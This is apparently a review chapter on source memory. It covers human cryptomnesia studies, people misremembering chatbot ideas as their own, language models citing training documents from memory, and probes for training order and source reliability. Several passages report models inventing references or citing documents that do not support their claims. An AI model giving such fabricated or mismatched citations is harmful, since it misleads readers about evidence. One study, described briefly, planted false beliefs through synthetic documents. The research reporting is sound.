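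*Social influences on unconscious plagiarism and anti-plagiarism* (2016), by Hollins and other researchers, tested the effects of sex and the partner's presence again. Both effects appeared when people recalled ideas from just one person, but disappeared when they recalled their own and their partner's ideas together and assigned each to its source. The partner's presence had made people less willing to write down ideas from the wrong person, presumably because it reminded them that an idea might be someone else's, but it had not changed which ideas came to mind.

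Inventing something new also seems to distract people from checking where their ideas come from. Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1997) found that people made more source errors while devising solutions to a problem than when they only judged ideas the experimenter showed them. According to Elliman, they plagiarised less when the researchers told them to check the source of each idea carefully, and more when they had to hurry. They also plagiarised less when they were alone with the experimenter, and so less anonymous.

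People are more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they have improved it, even when asked directly where it came from. In a 2007 experiment by Stark and Perfect, which Sinha, Singh and Kumar (2009) summarise in *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature*, participants had to identify the source of each idea instead of recalling their own. Elliman reports that they claimed 8.8% of the other people's ideas they had improved, compared with 3.3% of those they had imagined and 3.1% of those they had heard again.

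Asking people where an idea came from cannot help when the details they remember are misleading. If the neighbour remembers the effort she put into an idea for a warning label but not the conversation that started it, she can examine her memory carefully and still conclude that the idea was hers.

### Strength, monitoring or taking credit

Marsh and Bower explained cryptomnesia by proposing that people judge an idea's source by how strongly they remember it. On this account, people treat an idea as new if their memory of it is weak, as their own if it is strong, and as someone else's if it falls in between. This usually works, because people remember what they produced better than what they heard. It fails when they remember someone else's idea unusually strongly, or so weakly that it seems new.

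Marsh and Landau (1995) found support for this account. Between the two main stages of their experiment, they timed people as they judged whether strings of letters were words. People respond faster to words that are more active in memory, and the participants responded faster to the other party's words that they later plagiarised. In another experiment, some people produced their solutions 20 minutes before a computer gave its own, and others 20 minutes after. The first group's ideas had had longer to fade than the computer's, and this group plagiarised more, as the account predicts.

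Memory strength does not explain the effect of improving an idea, however. In Perfect and Stark's experiment with objects, students recalled an average of 1.4 of their own ideas that they had left alone, 2.4 that they had improved and 2.8 that they had imagined. Imagining strengthened memory at least as much as improving did. If strong memories seem like one's own, students should have claimed other people's imagined ideas as often as the improved ones, but they claimed far fewer.

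Music may work differently. Rainsford repeated Stark and Perfect's procedure with melodies and found no evidence that improving a melody increased plagiarism by itself. Hearing a melody again increased both errors, whatever people did with it, which fits an account based on strength. Repeatedly hearing "He's So Fine", a hit, could therefore have been enough for Harrison to mistake it for his own, even if he never worked on it. Rainsford also tried to weaken people's memory of the melodies by playing two minutes of random notes at two points before the test, but this did not reduce plagiarism.

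A second explanation is that people don't check their memories carefully enough. The effects of distraction, time pressure and the partner's presence support it. A 2007 study by McCabe and colleagues, also summarised by Sinha and colleagues, supports it too. Older adults made both errors more often than younger ones, and differences in recall and working memory accounted for the age difference in generate-new errors.

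Carelessness doesn't fully explain these errors, though, because effort helps only when people have reliable details to check. Stark and colleagues offered participants money to avoid plagiarising. According to Elliman, errors fell slightly, but 75% still claimed at least one idea that was not theirs, 92% offered at least one old idea as new, and nobody earned the reward.

The third explanation is that people want the credit. Some psychologists have called the error "kleptomnesia", and people tend to overestimate their share of joint work. When Ross and Sicoly (1979) asked married couples about their contributions to housework, the shares the two spouses claimed often added up to more than 100%. But cryptomnesia researchers had nearly always asked people to recall their own ideas, so they could detect when people claimed someone else's idea but not when people credited their own idea to someone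 else.

Hollins and colleagues therefore asked half of the participants in one experiment to recall their partner's ideas instead of their own. These participants listed their own ideas as their partner's more often than the others listed their partner's ideas as their own. The proportion of such errors in their answers was about twice as high, both after a day and after a week.

People gave away more items than they claimed mostly because their own items came to mind more easily, not because they were generous. In the experiment that recorded everything that came to mind, participants trying to recall their partner's items wrote down an average of 35 of them, along with 41 of their own. As a share of the items recalled from each person, the errors were nearly equal. After a week, people gave away about 25% of the items they recalled of their own and claimed 24% of those they recalled of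 their partner's.

These results count against a general bias towards taking credit. They are weaker evidence about disputes over songs or scientific discoveries, because a student gains nothing from being credited with the word "horse". Working on the ideas can also change which error is more common. In the experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones, people credited their own ideas to others more often than they claimed other people's, except when they had improved the ideas, where the pattern reversed. Public cases also exaggerate how often people claim others' ideas, since a songwriter who mistakenly credits his own tune to somebody else is unlikely to end up in court.

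### Ideas from a chatbot

With a chatbot, people can easily take an idea from elsewhere and develop it themselves, as Stark and Perfect's participants did. Zindulka and colleagues separated these two steps in a preregistered experiment that tested 184 people after about a week. The next table gives their statistical model's estimates for all four combinations of idea and sentence.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea (0–100) |
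|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85 |
| With chatbot | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80 |
| Own | With chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80 |
| With chatbot | With chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 79 |

When participants had come up with the idea and written the sentence themselves, they were right about where the idea came from roughly 12 times for every time they were wrong. When they had written their own sentence about a chatbot's idea, the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower, and they were wrong more often than right. The odds were 86% lower when the chatbot had written a sentence about their idea, and about 70% lower when both had come from the chatbot. The effects on memory for where the sentence came from were smaller, and using the chatbot for only one of the two steps lowered the odds of a correct answer by 63% to 65%.

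Participants therefore claimed about 62% of the chatbot's ideas that they had written up themselves. This looks like the effect of improving someone's idea, but participants may instead have judged each idea by the style of the sentence they saw. Style seems to have mattered, because participants credited the chatbot with 36% of their own ideas when it had helped with the sentence, but with only 8% when they had written the sentence alone. Having worked on an idea might explain why people claim it, but it can't explain why they would credit their own ideas to the chatbot. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing people the original ideas instead of the sentences. If writing about an idea makes it seem like one's own, people should still claim more of the ideas that they wrote up themselves.

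Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their confidence about the chatbot's ideas was about the same whether they had been right 38% or 79% of the time, and in the two mixed conditions it differed little between right and wrong answers. At the end, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. Some journals and courts require people to declare what they produced with AI, sometimes months later, and an honest declaration from memory could be badly wrong.

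Zindulka and colleagues call the loss of accuracy an "AI memory gap", but the experiment had no human partners, so it cannot show that people confuse their ideas with a chatbot's more than with another person's. It also tested only one of the two errors, because participants judged ideas they had already used and were not asked to come up with new ones. How often people later offer a chatbot's old suggestion as their own new idea is still an open question.

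## Models that know the answer and cannot name the document

A language model makes an internal citation when it names a source from its weights alone, for example when it states a fact about grapefruit juice and then cites a medical paper. With a search tool, it could fetch the paper and copy the title.

A search can fail or return the wrong documents, and a just-fetched document reveals little about what the model learned in training.

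### What ordinary training teaches about sources

During ordinary training, a model may have to predict the word "grapefruit" in a warning about simvastatin. Having learned that the two interact helps with this prediction, while the title of the page matters much less. A page's title, if it has one, usually comes first, so the model is trained to predict the fact from the title but rarely the title from the fact.

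Language models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often fail to produce A when given B, a weakness known as the reversal curse. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models released since July 2024. They found that the reversal curse had weakened but not disappeared.

Scientific writing is an exception, because authors often name a source straight after a claim. A model trained on many such sentences can learn which paper people cite for the grapefruit effect. But it learns this from documents that cite the paper, and the paper itself may not have been in its training data. In that case, the model would name a paper that supports its answer well but is not where it learned the answer.

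### Invented biographies

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) reports the first controlled test of whether a different kind of training could teach a model to cite the documents it learned from. The researchers wrote 100,000 short documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people, such as where Lora Johnston works. Each document had an identifier made from the first three letters of the people's surnames, like "bro-goo-aus-joh".

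Each fact appeared in only one document, so it had one correct source. The people were invented, so the model could not have learned about them anywhere else. Unless the model guessed, the document that supported its answer was therefore the one it had learned the answer from.

The researchers further trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on ten passes through these documents. They then trained it to answer questions about half of the documents and give an identifier after each answer. The test questions were about the other half, which the model had never practised citing. The software restricted it to existing identifiers, so it could name the wrong document but could not invent one.

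When the identifier appeared at the start of the training documents, the model answered far fewer questions correctly. The researchers suggest that it had learned to produce facts after an identifier, which the test questions did not include. When the identifier appeared once, at the end, the model answered most questions correctly but could seldom name the right document.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing. With the identifier at the end of the document, the model was trained to produce it after the full text, but the test gave it only a question and one fact. They therefore put the identifier after every sentence. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.9% after training with no identifiers. Its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of its correct answers, so it got both the answer and the source right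 for about 42% of all questions.

The model could have guessed the source from the surname. A question about Lora Johnston suggests an identifier containing "joh", even to a model that remembers nothing about the document. To check this, the researchers compared questions about different people with the same surname and found that the model's ten most likely identifiers barely overlapped. They also replaced the surnames with random eight-digit numbers, which offer no clue. The model still named the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers, so most of its success did not depend on the surnames. It also answered more of the questions correctly (95.9%), so the change made sources harder to name without making the facts harder to learn.

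Copying a fact into other documents improved the model's answers but not its citations. Citations improved only when the model saw the same document several times with its sentences in a different order each time. A fact copied into several documents has several true sources, which makes it harder for a model to choose one.

Putting identifiers after every sentence added about 80% to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Khalifa and colleagues found a method that adds less text, in which the identifier appears once at the end of the document and the model learns to recite the rest before giving the identifier. This also produced reasonable citations, presumably because reciting the text recreates the conditions under which the model learned the identifier.

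### Real documents and their titles

Real documents are longer than these biographies and express the same fact in many ways. *CITE PRETRAIN* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested internal citation on four collections totaling about 390 million tokens: Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers, and about 7,000 fictional documents written too recently for the models to have seen them. The models had to cite documents by title.

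The main experiments used Qwen-2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. In passive indexing, the researchers trained a model on the documents with the title added at the end of each chunk of text. In active indexing, they added practice questions written by other models. Some questions gave a title and asked for a fact from that document. For simvastatin, one could be, "According to *Taking Statins Safely*, which juice should patients avoid?" Others required facts from two to four related documents, and the answer named a title after each claim.

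All versions then learned the required format from the same set of example questions and answers. One version skipped indexing and began with this step. During testing, the software restricted the Qwen models' citations to titles from the collections.

Each cell in the table gives the answer score, then citation precision, both out of 100. For the fictional documents and science papers, citation precision is the share of citations that named the document the question came from. For Wikipedia and the web pages, it is the share that supported the claim, as judged by a separate model. Answers were also scored by different methods, so their scores are comparable only within a column.

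| Model and training | Fictional documents | Science papers | Wikipedia | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, no indexing | 24.2 / 0.9 | 65.9 / 0.6 | 19.1 / 20.0 | 11.5 / 5.9 |
| Qwen 7B, passive indexing | 24.8 / 2.4 | 65.7 / 2.4 | 21.5 / 24.1 | 14.5 / 8.9 |
| Qwen 7B, active indexing | 31.9 / 24.4 | 66.6 / 32.6 | 27.6 / 30.9 | 17.6 / 29.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 93.0 / 0.0 | 52.7 / 23.0 | 29.6 / 0.0 |

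Passive indexing of the fictional documents added almost nothing to the model's answers. The indexed model scored 24.8 for answers, while the version that had never seen the documents scored 24.2 and must have guessed or inferred them. The indexed model's score of 2.4 for citations therefore does not show that it knew facts but not their sources, because a model cannot be expected to name the source of a fact it has not learned.

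The science papers provide better evidence of a dissociation between answering and citing. The answer score stayed at about 66 with all three kinds of training, while citation precision rose from 0.6 to 32.6. The model could evidently answer the questions before it could name the papers.

GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, had the widest gap. It scored 93.0 on the science questions, but none of its citations matched. It may still have named suitable papers, because only one paper counted as right for each question and the researchers could not restrict it to a list of titles, as they had with Qwen. They also used GPT-4.1 to rate the science answers, including its own. Its citation score of zero for web pages is even less informative, because another model had written some of the titles for the experiment and GPT-4.1 could not have known them.

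Putting the title after each fact had worked for the biographies, but it raised citation precision on the fictional documents only from 2.4 to 2.5. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigid sentences in the earlier experiment, where the questions stated facts in nearly the same words as the documents. The number of training passes may also have mattered, since TinyLlama made ten passes through its documents and Qwen only three.

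Active indexing used far more text than passive indexing, about seven times the size of the original collections. To test whether the amount of text alone explained its success, the researchers varied the extra training on the fictional documents. Repeating the documents did not improve citations. Rewording the facts without teaching the model to use the titles worked less well than active indexing. Active indexing was still improving when the added text reached 16 times the size of the original.

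Larger models benefited more from active indexing. With it, citation precision on the fictional documents was 10.5 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 24.4 for the 7-billion model and 30.8 for the 14-billion model. With passive indexing, the same three models scored 1.8, 2.4 and 2.0, so size alone did not improve citation in this range.

### Recognising a document and naming it from a fact

A model that cannot cite a document may still have learned its title, just as the neighbour might recognise a leaflet if shown it, even though the fact about grapefruit juice doesn't bring it to mind. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving 7-billion-parameter models different amounts of information about a fictional document and checking whether they ranked its title first. The models did not have to write the title out, so the difficulty of producing a long string of words cannot explain poor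 scores.

| What the model received | Passive indexing | Passive indexing with more repetition | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Repeating the documents more often raised identification from the full text from 27.0% to 74.6%. Identification from the model's own answer stayed low, falling from 7.8% to 6.0%. The researchers conclude that repetition harmed the model's ability to use what it had memorised. But the right title was among the top ten slightly more often after repetition (up from 19.6% to 22.4%), so it is safer to conclude that repetition did not help.

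The model with more repetition had therefore stored a link between the document and its title, but it could usually use that link only when it had nearly all of the text. Khalifa and colleagues found the same difficulty when the identifier came at the end of the document. When a model fails to cite a source, training may still have left a record of it that a different prompt would reach.

With active indexing, the model did well on all four tests, but it still identified the document more often from the correct answer than from its own answer. Some of its own answers were wrong and would have pointed to other documents.

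### Guessing the title

A model can sometimes name the right document without having learned where the fact came from. Wikipedia articles are mostly named after their subjects, so a model asked when the Eiffel Tower opened can guess the title "Eiffel Tower" even if it doesn't know the date. People guess sources in a similar way when they credit a medical statement to a doctor.

Guessing probably explains much of the success on Wikipedia in the table, where Qwen reached a citation precision of 20.0 with no indexing. Huang and colleagues found a clearer sign of guessing in a preliminary test with a smaller Llama model, also without indexing. The model answered only 34.7% of a set of trivia questions correctly, but 59.6% of its citations were right. It needed only to recognise the subject of a question to cite the right page, so the result may not show source memory without item memory. The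 researchers add that models also memorise many Wikipedia titles in ordinary training, which makes such guesses possible.

The same habit produces errors when the obvious title is wrong. Asked when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023, one model correctly answered 19 May but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen". The fact came from a fictional document, "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". For a question about technology in Boston, a model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", which sounds relevant but did not contain the fact. CJ's car park was a similarly plausible source for NCP.

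To test whether active indexing had only made the model better at guessing, Huang and colleagues measured how close each question and answer was in meaning to all 6,822 titles of the fictional documents. For over 90% of the questions, at least one wrong title was closer than the right one, so choosing the closest title would usually have failed. The right title ranked 208th on average. They then divided the questions into four groups by the rank of the right title.

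| How easy the title was to guess | Average rank of the right title | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 55.9 |
| Medium | 10 | 49.6 |
| Hard | 60 | 40.1 |
| Very hard | 761 | 40.0 |

Precision was about 16 points higher when the title was easy to guess, so the model seems to have used clues in the titles when it could. But precision still reached 40.0 when hundreds of other titles were closer, which simple guessing cannot explain. The model could have found clues that the similarity measure missed, but they would have to be very informative to pick the right title from nearly 7,000 so often.

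### Does the cited document explain the answer?

These scores show whether a model named a document that supports its answer, but they are weaker evidence about whether that document caused the answer. Even as a measure of support, requiring one particular document is too strict, because others may state the same fact. Huang and colleagues found that in 7% of cases on the fictional documents, their best 7-billion-parameter model cited a different document that also supported its answer. In another 6.2%, it cited the right document but gave a wrong answer.

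The science papers show how a document can support a model's answer without having caused it. Qwen scored 65.9 on the science questions before training on the papers and 66.6 after active indexing, so active indexing taught the model to cite the papers but had almost no effect on its answers. The model may have read some of the same papers in its original training, so a cited paper could still have been a causal source, but the citation doesn't show that it was.

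Huang and colleagues argue that active indexing makes the document that supports an answer more likely to be the one that caused the model to give it, because training presents each fact with its document's title. A model that produces both the fact and the title has probably learned them together. But it may also have learned the fact separately, in which case it would give the same answer even if the developers had left the document out of the training data.

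Khalifa and colleagues came closer to a test of causation, because their model could hardly have learned about invented people from anything but the documents in the experiment. But they used an artificial set of documents and a very small model. The largest model that Huang and colleagues trained had 14 billion parameters, and they say they don't know whether active indexing would keep its advantage in much larger models. Neither experiment can show how well today's leading models cite from their weights.

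### Recent models answering without search

Early chatbots often invented references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. In 2026, Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, though some other models still did. This is evidence about citing from memory only insofar as the models worked without web search.

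In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models without web search, including some released as late as May 2026. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it. Overall, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%, and 31.8% of their responses gave a real paper with every detail correct.

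The difference in tasks may partly explain why this result is so much worse than Queen and Zou's. In a literature review, a model can choose papers it knows well, whereas here it had to find one for a particular sentence. For 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference had itself been invented, so there was no original to recover, though another real paper might have fitted. Topaz and colleagues checked only whether the papers existed and whether the details were right, so a reference they counted as correct may have nothing to do with the passage.

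Models often got part of a reference right. When they named a real paper with a working identifier, they gave the right journal 97.1% of the time and the right year 95.8% of the time, but the right authors only 51.7% of the time. They typically got the first author right and made up the others. This is probably because other papers often shorten a reference to the first author's name and "et al.", so that name appears in the training text far more often than the other authors' names.

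Models that name real papers about equally often can still differ widely in how often they get the authors right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a real paper in 77.6% and 76.6% of responses, but Opus 4.6 gave the right authors for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet 4.5 for only 28.7%.

A model could also say that it doesn't know the source, as the neighbour did. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, and every other model in less than 3%. Because it declined so often, Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references (10.2% of all responses), but 21.3% of the references it did give were invented.

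In mathematics, newer models cite more sources. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) gave research problems to eight open-weight models with no internet access and checked every reference in their reasoning. Over half of the 720 attempts contained at least one invented reference. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, mentioned an average of 4.9 sources per attempt and invented 0.5 of them, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, from 2026, mentioned 57.8 and invented 11.6. The number of invented references rose from the older model to the newer one in all four pairs tested, but their share of all references rose in only two.

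The paper suggests that developers now train models to search for and cite sources, and that the models keep citing when they have no search tool, but none of its experiments test this explanation. There is separate evidence that models cite out of habit even when given documents. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), four models attached citations to between 89% and 100% of the claims they had drawn from their weights, although the cited documents gave a different answer.

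## What training leaves behind about a fact's origin

When a model gives a correct answer but names the wrong document, its training may have left no information about the right one, or the model may have some information that it fails to use. The second happened in Huang and colleagues' experiments on internal citation, where a model that had trained on its documents many times could usually match a title to the full text but rarely to a single fact from it. Eyewitnesses can similarly fail to use what they remember about a source unless someone asks for it.

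Psychologists can only ask a witness better questions, but researchers studying a model can also examine the numbers it computes while answering and estimate how different training documents would have changed its answer.

### Early and late facts

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to the next layer. To find out whether the activations contain a certain piece of information, researchers often train a linear probe. To tell facts learned early from facts learned late, for example, the probe multiplies each activation in the list $h$ by its own weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold:

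$$\text{answer "late" if } w \cdot h + c > 0, \text{ otherwise "early"}.$$

The researchers choose $w$ and $c$ using examples with known answers, then test the probe on other examples. A probe this simple can compute little on its own, so if it succeeds, the activations probably contain the information in an accessible form. This does not show that the model uses the information.

In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) further trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters, on six sets of questions and answers about famous people. They trained it on one set after another, with five passes through each, so they knew the order in which it had seen them. Each person appeared in only one set. They replaced each person's name with a random string throughout, so that Cleopatra might become "xyzab", and the model's earlier training therefore gave no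 clue to which set she was in.

The researchers then asked the model about each string in a form it had not seen in this training, such as "What does xyzab mean?", and recorded the activations. A probe distinguished people in the first set from people in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probe had not been trained on these people, so it could not have memorised their sets. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. The average activations for the six sets, plotted in two dimensions, lay roughly on a straight line in the order of training.

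The probe's accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers mixed the six sets from the start, which suggests that the order of training produced the signal. They also found the same signal in models from another family, Qwen2.5, and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

The probe may be detecting confidence, if the model is more confident about what it learned recently. To test this, the researchers matched early and late examples on seven measures of the model's output, including its confidence in the next token, and separately on six measures of its activations, such as their overall size. At most positions in the text, matching reduced the probe's accuracy little more than discarding the same number of examples at random. Confidence therefore does not fully explain the signal, and the researchers do not know what does.

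They also tested whether a model could report this information. They trained a model on just two sets, one after the other, then trained it to answer "A" or "B" when asked which stage a string came from. For strings left out of this extra training, it answered correctly 79.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The first two stages had evidently left information about training order that the model could learn to report. But the reports depended on the extra training, and the researchers do not claim that models use this information when they answer ordinary questions.

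### Recency is not a memory of a document

The signal might reflect when the model first encountered a person in training, or when it last did. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by training the six-stage model again on one of its earlier sets. If the signal reflected the first encounter, the repeated set should have kept its place in the order. Instead, it moved to the most recent end, and sometimes the sets that had followed it also moved and swapped places.

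Extra training had a similar effect to more recent training. When the model made 15 passes through a set instead of five, the set moved further towards the recent end. The researchers expect that a large enough difference in passes would reverse the order of two sets, so something learned thoroughly long ago could look like something learned briefly and recently. If Marsh and Bower are right that people judge where an idea came from by how strongly they remember it, people may make a similar mistake.

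"Recency" doesn't quite describe what the probe detects. In another test, the researchers followed the six stages with 30 passes through all the sets mixed together. The model had then seen every set equally recently, and nothing in the new training rewarded it for keeping them apart. The probe still distinguished the first set from the sixth with about 63% accuracy. Some trace of the original order had survived, but at that accuracy the probe's result is weak evidence about any one person.

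A memory of a document would need to contain much more than how recently the model trained on it. If a model trains on a journal article about simvastatin and an advertisement for grapefruit juice in the same hour, recency cannot show which of them warned about the drug, let alone who wrote the warning. Similarly, a person who knows only that she learned something "quite recently" has not remembered its source.

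A further experiment by the same researchers came closer to testing memory for a particular training text. They included every person in both of two stages but asked different questions in each, so one stage might give a person's date of birth and the other their occupation. The probe had to identify which stage had contained a given question about a given person. It was right only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not do this at all. The stronger signal in the main experiment apparently reflected the people the model had learned about much more than the individual texts it had learned from.

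All of this concerns further training in separate blocks, but developers usually shuffle the documents when they first train a model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) found that order leaves a trace in shuffled training too, because models are more likely to memorise text they see later. The researchers tested over 40 models made by further training a model from one of two open families, Pythia or OLMo. In all but six, the probability the model gave to a training text was correlated with the text's position in the original order so strongly that chance would produce such a result less than once in 100 million times. However, the test combines faint signals from many texts, and whoever runs it must already have those texts and know their order. It does not give a model a way to identify when it learned that grapefruit juice affects simvastatin.

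### Learning which sources to rely on

A source can also affect what a model learns without leaving a record of itself. If encyclopedia articles usually agree with a model's other training documents and forum posts often do not, the model could learn to take in more from encyclopedias than from forums. Researchers found the first evidence for this in 2023.

In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented publications, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of each one. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unsourced descriptions, each matching one of the two publications. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20, for which it had seen only the conflicting descriptions.

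| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

Nobody told the model which publication was reliable, so it must have learned this by comparing separate documents. But it had trained on both descriptions of every chatbot, so it might have stored both and learned only which one to repeat.

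In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024; first version 2023) tested whether a source's reliability also affects what a model learns. They trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions that matched made-up names to famous people. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which represented sources. Definitions that began with one string agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training data, while those that began with the other did not. For example, a definition of the second kind might say that "abc" meant Socrates, although the answers about "abc" were false of Socrates.

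In a second stage, the model trained on new definitions that began with the same two strings, but without questions and answers to check them against. It later answered more questions correctly about names introduced by the reliable string than about names introduced by the other. The difference was small, but it held across 20 runs with different random strings and people. It was larger in larger models and when the strings had indicated reliability more consistently.

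The researchers also included definitions with a third string that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the person's name, the model did better with this new string than with the reliable one, so the first stage did not simply make the model more receptive to the reliable string. It may have made the model less receptive to both familiar strings, especially the unreliable one, but the researchers could not explain the result. When they combined the two stages into one, the reliable string did have the advantage.

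Later evidence is mixed. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on tens of thousands of invented documents that supported false claims, for example that people should bake cakes at 450°F. Making the people and institutions in the documents seem more or less credible had no strong effect on whether the model adopted the claims. The study does not directly replicate the 2023 work, because credibility came from how the documents described their sources rather than from a record that the model could check. Credibility may also have had little effect because so many documents agreed.

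In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) confirmed that models learn how reliable a label is. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which a label such as "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the label to a wrong option, the models chose that option at least 97% of the time, even when the label was the nonsense word "Florp". On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced label 5% of the time if the label had been right for half of the training questions, and 95% if it had always been right. But the labels were part of the question, so the experiment tested what a model follows when it answers, not how much it learns from a new document.

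Source labels can also make a model's initial training more efficient. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that mixing useful text with junk reduced the knowledge a model stored from the useful text by a factor of 20. Putting the same special token before every useful passage shrank that reduction to a factor of two, even without any explanation of what the token meant.

Web addresses have a similar effect on real documents. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's address before its text needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that addresses help mainly by grouping pages from the same source, since scrambled addresses could have the same effect.

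Khalifa and colleagues' model answered far fewer questions correctly when identifiers came before the documents in training. *Metadata Conditioning* avoids this problem by leaving addresses off the documents in the last part of training. The model can then answer without them, but this does not mean it can name the page a fact came from.

The sleeper effect is a human parallel. It is smaller when readers know from the start that a source is unreliable. These readers can forget the source and remain unpersuaded. Likewise, a model that learned less from an unreliable source would not need to remember the source later.

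### Estimating which documents influenced an answer

Neither recency nor a preference for reliable sources can identify the causal source of an answer. Retraining a large model without each document is too expensive, so researchers instead estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a training example counted slightly more, or slightly less as a step towards removing it. Each example pushes the model's weights in a certain direction during training. If that direction is similar to the one that would make the answer more probable, the example probably supports the answer. In the version that Chang and colleagues used, the influence of a passage $m$ on a question and answer $q$ is $\bar{G}(m) \cdot \bar{G}(q)$, where each $\bar{G}$ is a direction corrected for various distortions and scaled to length one, so the result lies between −1 and 1. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion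 Models* (2023) notes that researchers dispute what such approximations mean, so the estimates need an independent check.

Chang and colleagues checked their estimates by taking one extra training step on each chosen passage. The gains of less than 1% reported earlier came from a search of Wikipedia sentences. For each of about 5,400 facts, they also searched all 365 million of their model's training passages. The next table compares the top ten passages for each fact by ordinary word matching with the top ten by estimated influence.

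| How the researchers ranked passages | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 84.5% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Estimated influence | 51.5% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

The mean reciprocal rank measures how near the top the first supporting passage came. A fact scores 1 if that passage ranked first, one half if it ranked second, one third if it ranked third, and so on. Word matching was much better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages with the highest estimated influence raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much.

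A separate model judged whether each passage supported the fact. The researchers checked samples of its judgements by hand and found that about 12% were wrong, too few to explain a gap this large.

Many of the influential passages seem to have trained the model to give a particular kind of answer. About 62% contained at least part of the answer, whether or not they stated the fact. When the model wrongly said that the word "Présent" was English, one of the most influential passages was a web page that repeatedly listed an entry as available only in English and a few other languages. The page has no information about the word, but it could make "English" a more likely answer to any question about language.

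Other passages supplied one step of an inference. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. If a model infers the answer this way, the causal source might be one document that gives his birthplace and many others that link Amsterdam with Dutch, none of which needs to state his native language.

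The share of influential passages that stated a fact also depended on how common the fact was. When between 100 and 1,000 training passages mentioned both parts of a fact, such as a college and its country, nearly 40% of the most influential passages stated it. The share was lower for the most common facts, which had over 10,000 such passages. Some of the questions about these facts were faulty, including one about which country "City" is in. The model may also have learned common facts so early that further passages stating them had little effect by the end of training.

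Finding the document that best supports a model's answer is a separate problem. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, in *DataDignity*, wrote 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles to test how well different methods do this. They added articles on the same topics that lacked the answer to make word matching less useful.

### When no single source makes a difference

If thousands of pages state a fact, removing one of them should not change a model's answer. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Dai and Gifford measured an effect of this kind, which they call attribution decay. They tested only image generators called diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step.

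Dai and Gifford asked how much a generated picture $y$ could change if they removed one source from the training data and kept everything else the same, including the random noise. Let $y_i$ be the picture that the model would have produced without source $i$, and let $d$ measure the difference between two pictures. They define the counterfactual radius of $y$ as the largest change that removing any one source could produce:

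$$R(y) = \max_i \, d(y, y_i).$$

A small radius means that no single source made much difference to the picture. Calculating the radius by retraining would have required a new model for every source. The researchers therefore built each model from several smaller ones, trained these on different selections of the data and averaged their outputs. To remove a source, they switched off every smaller model that had trained on it.

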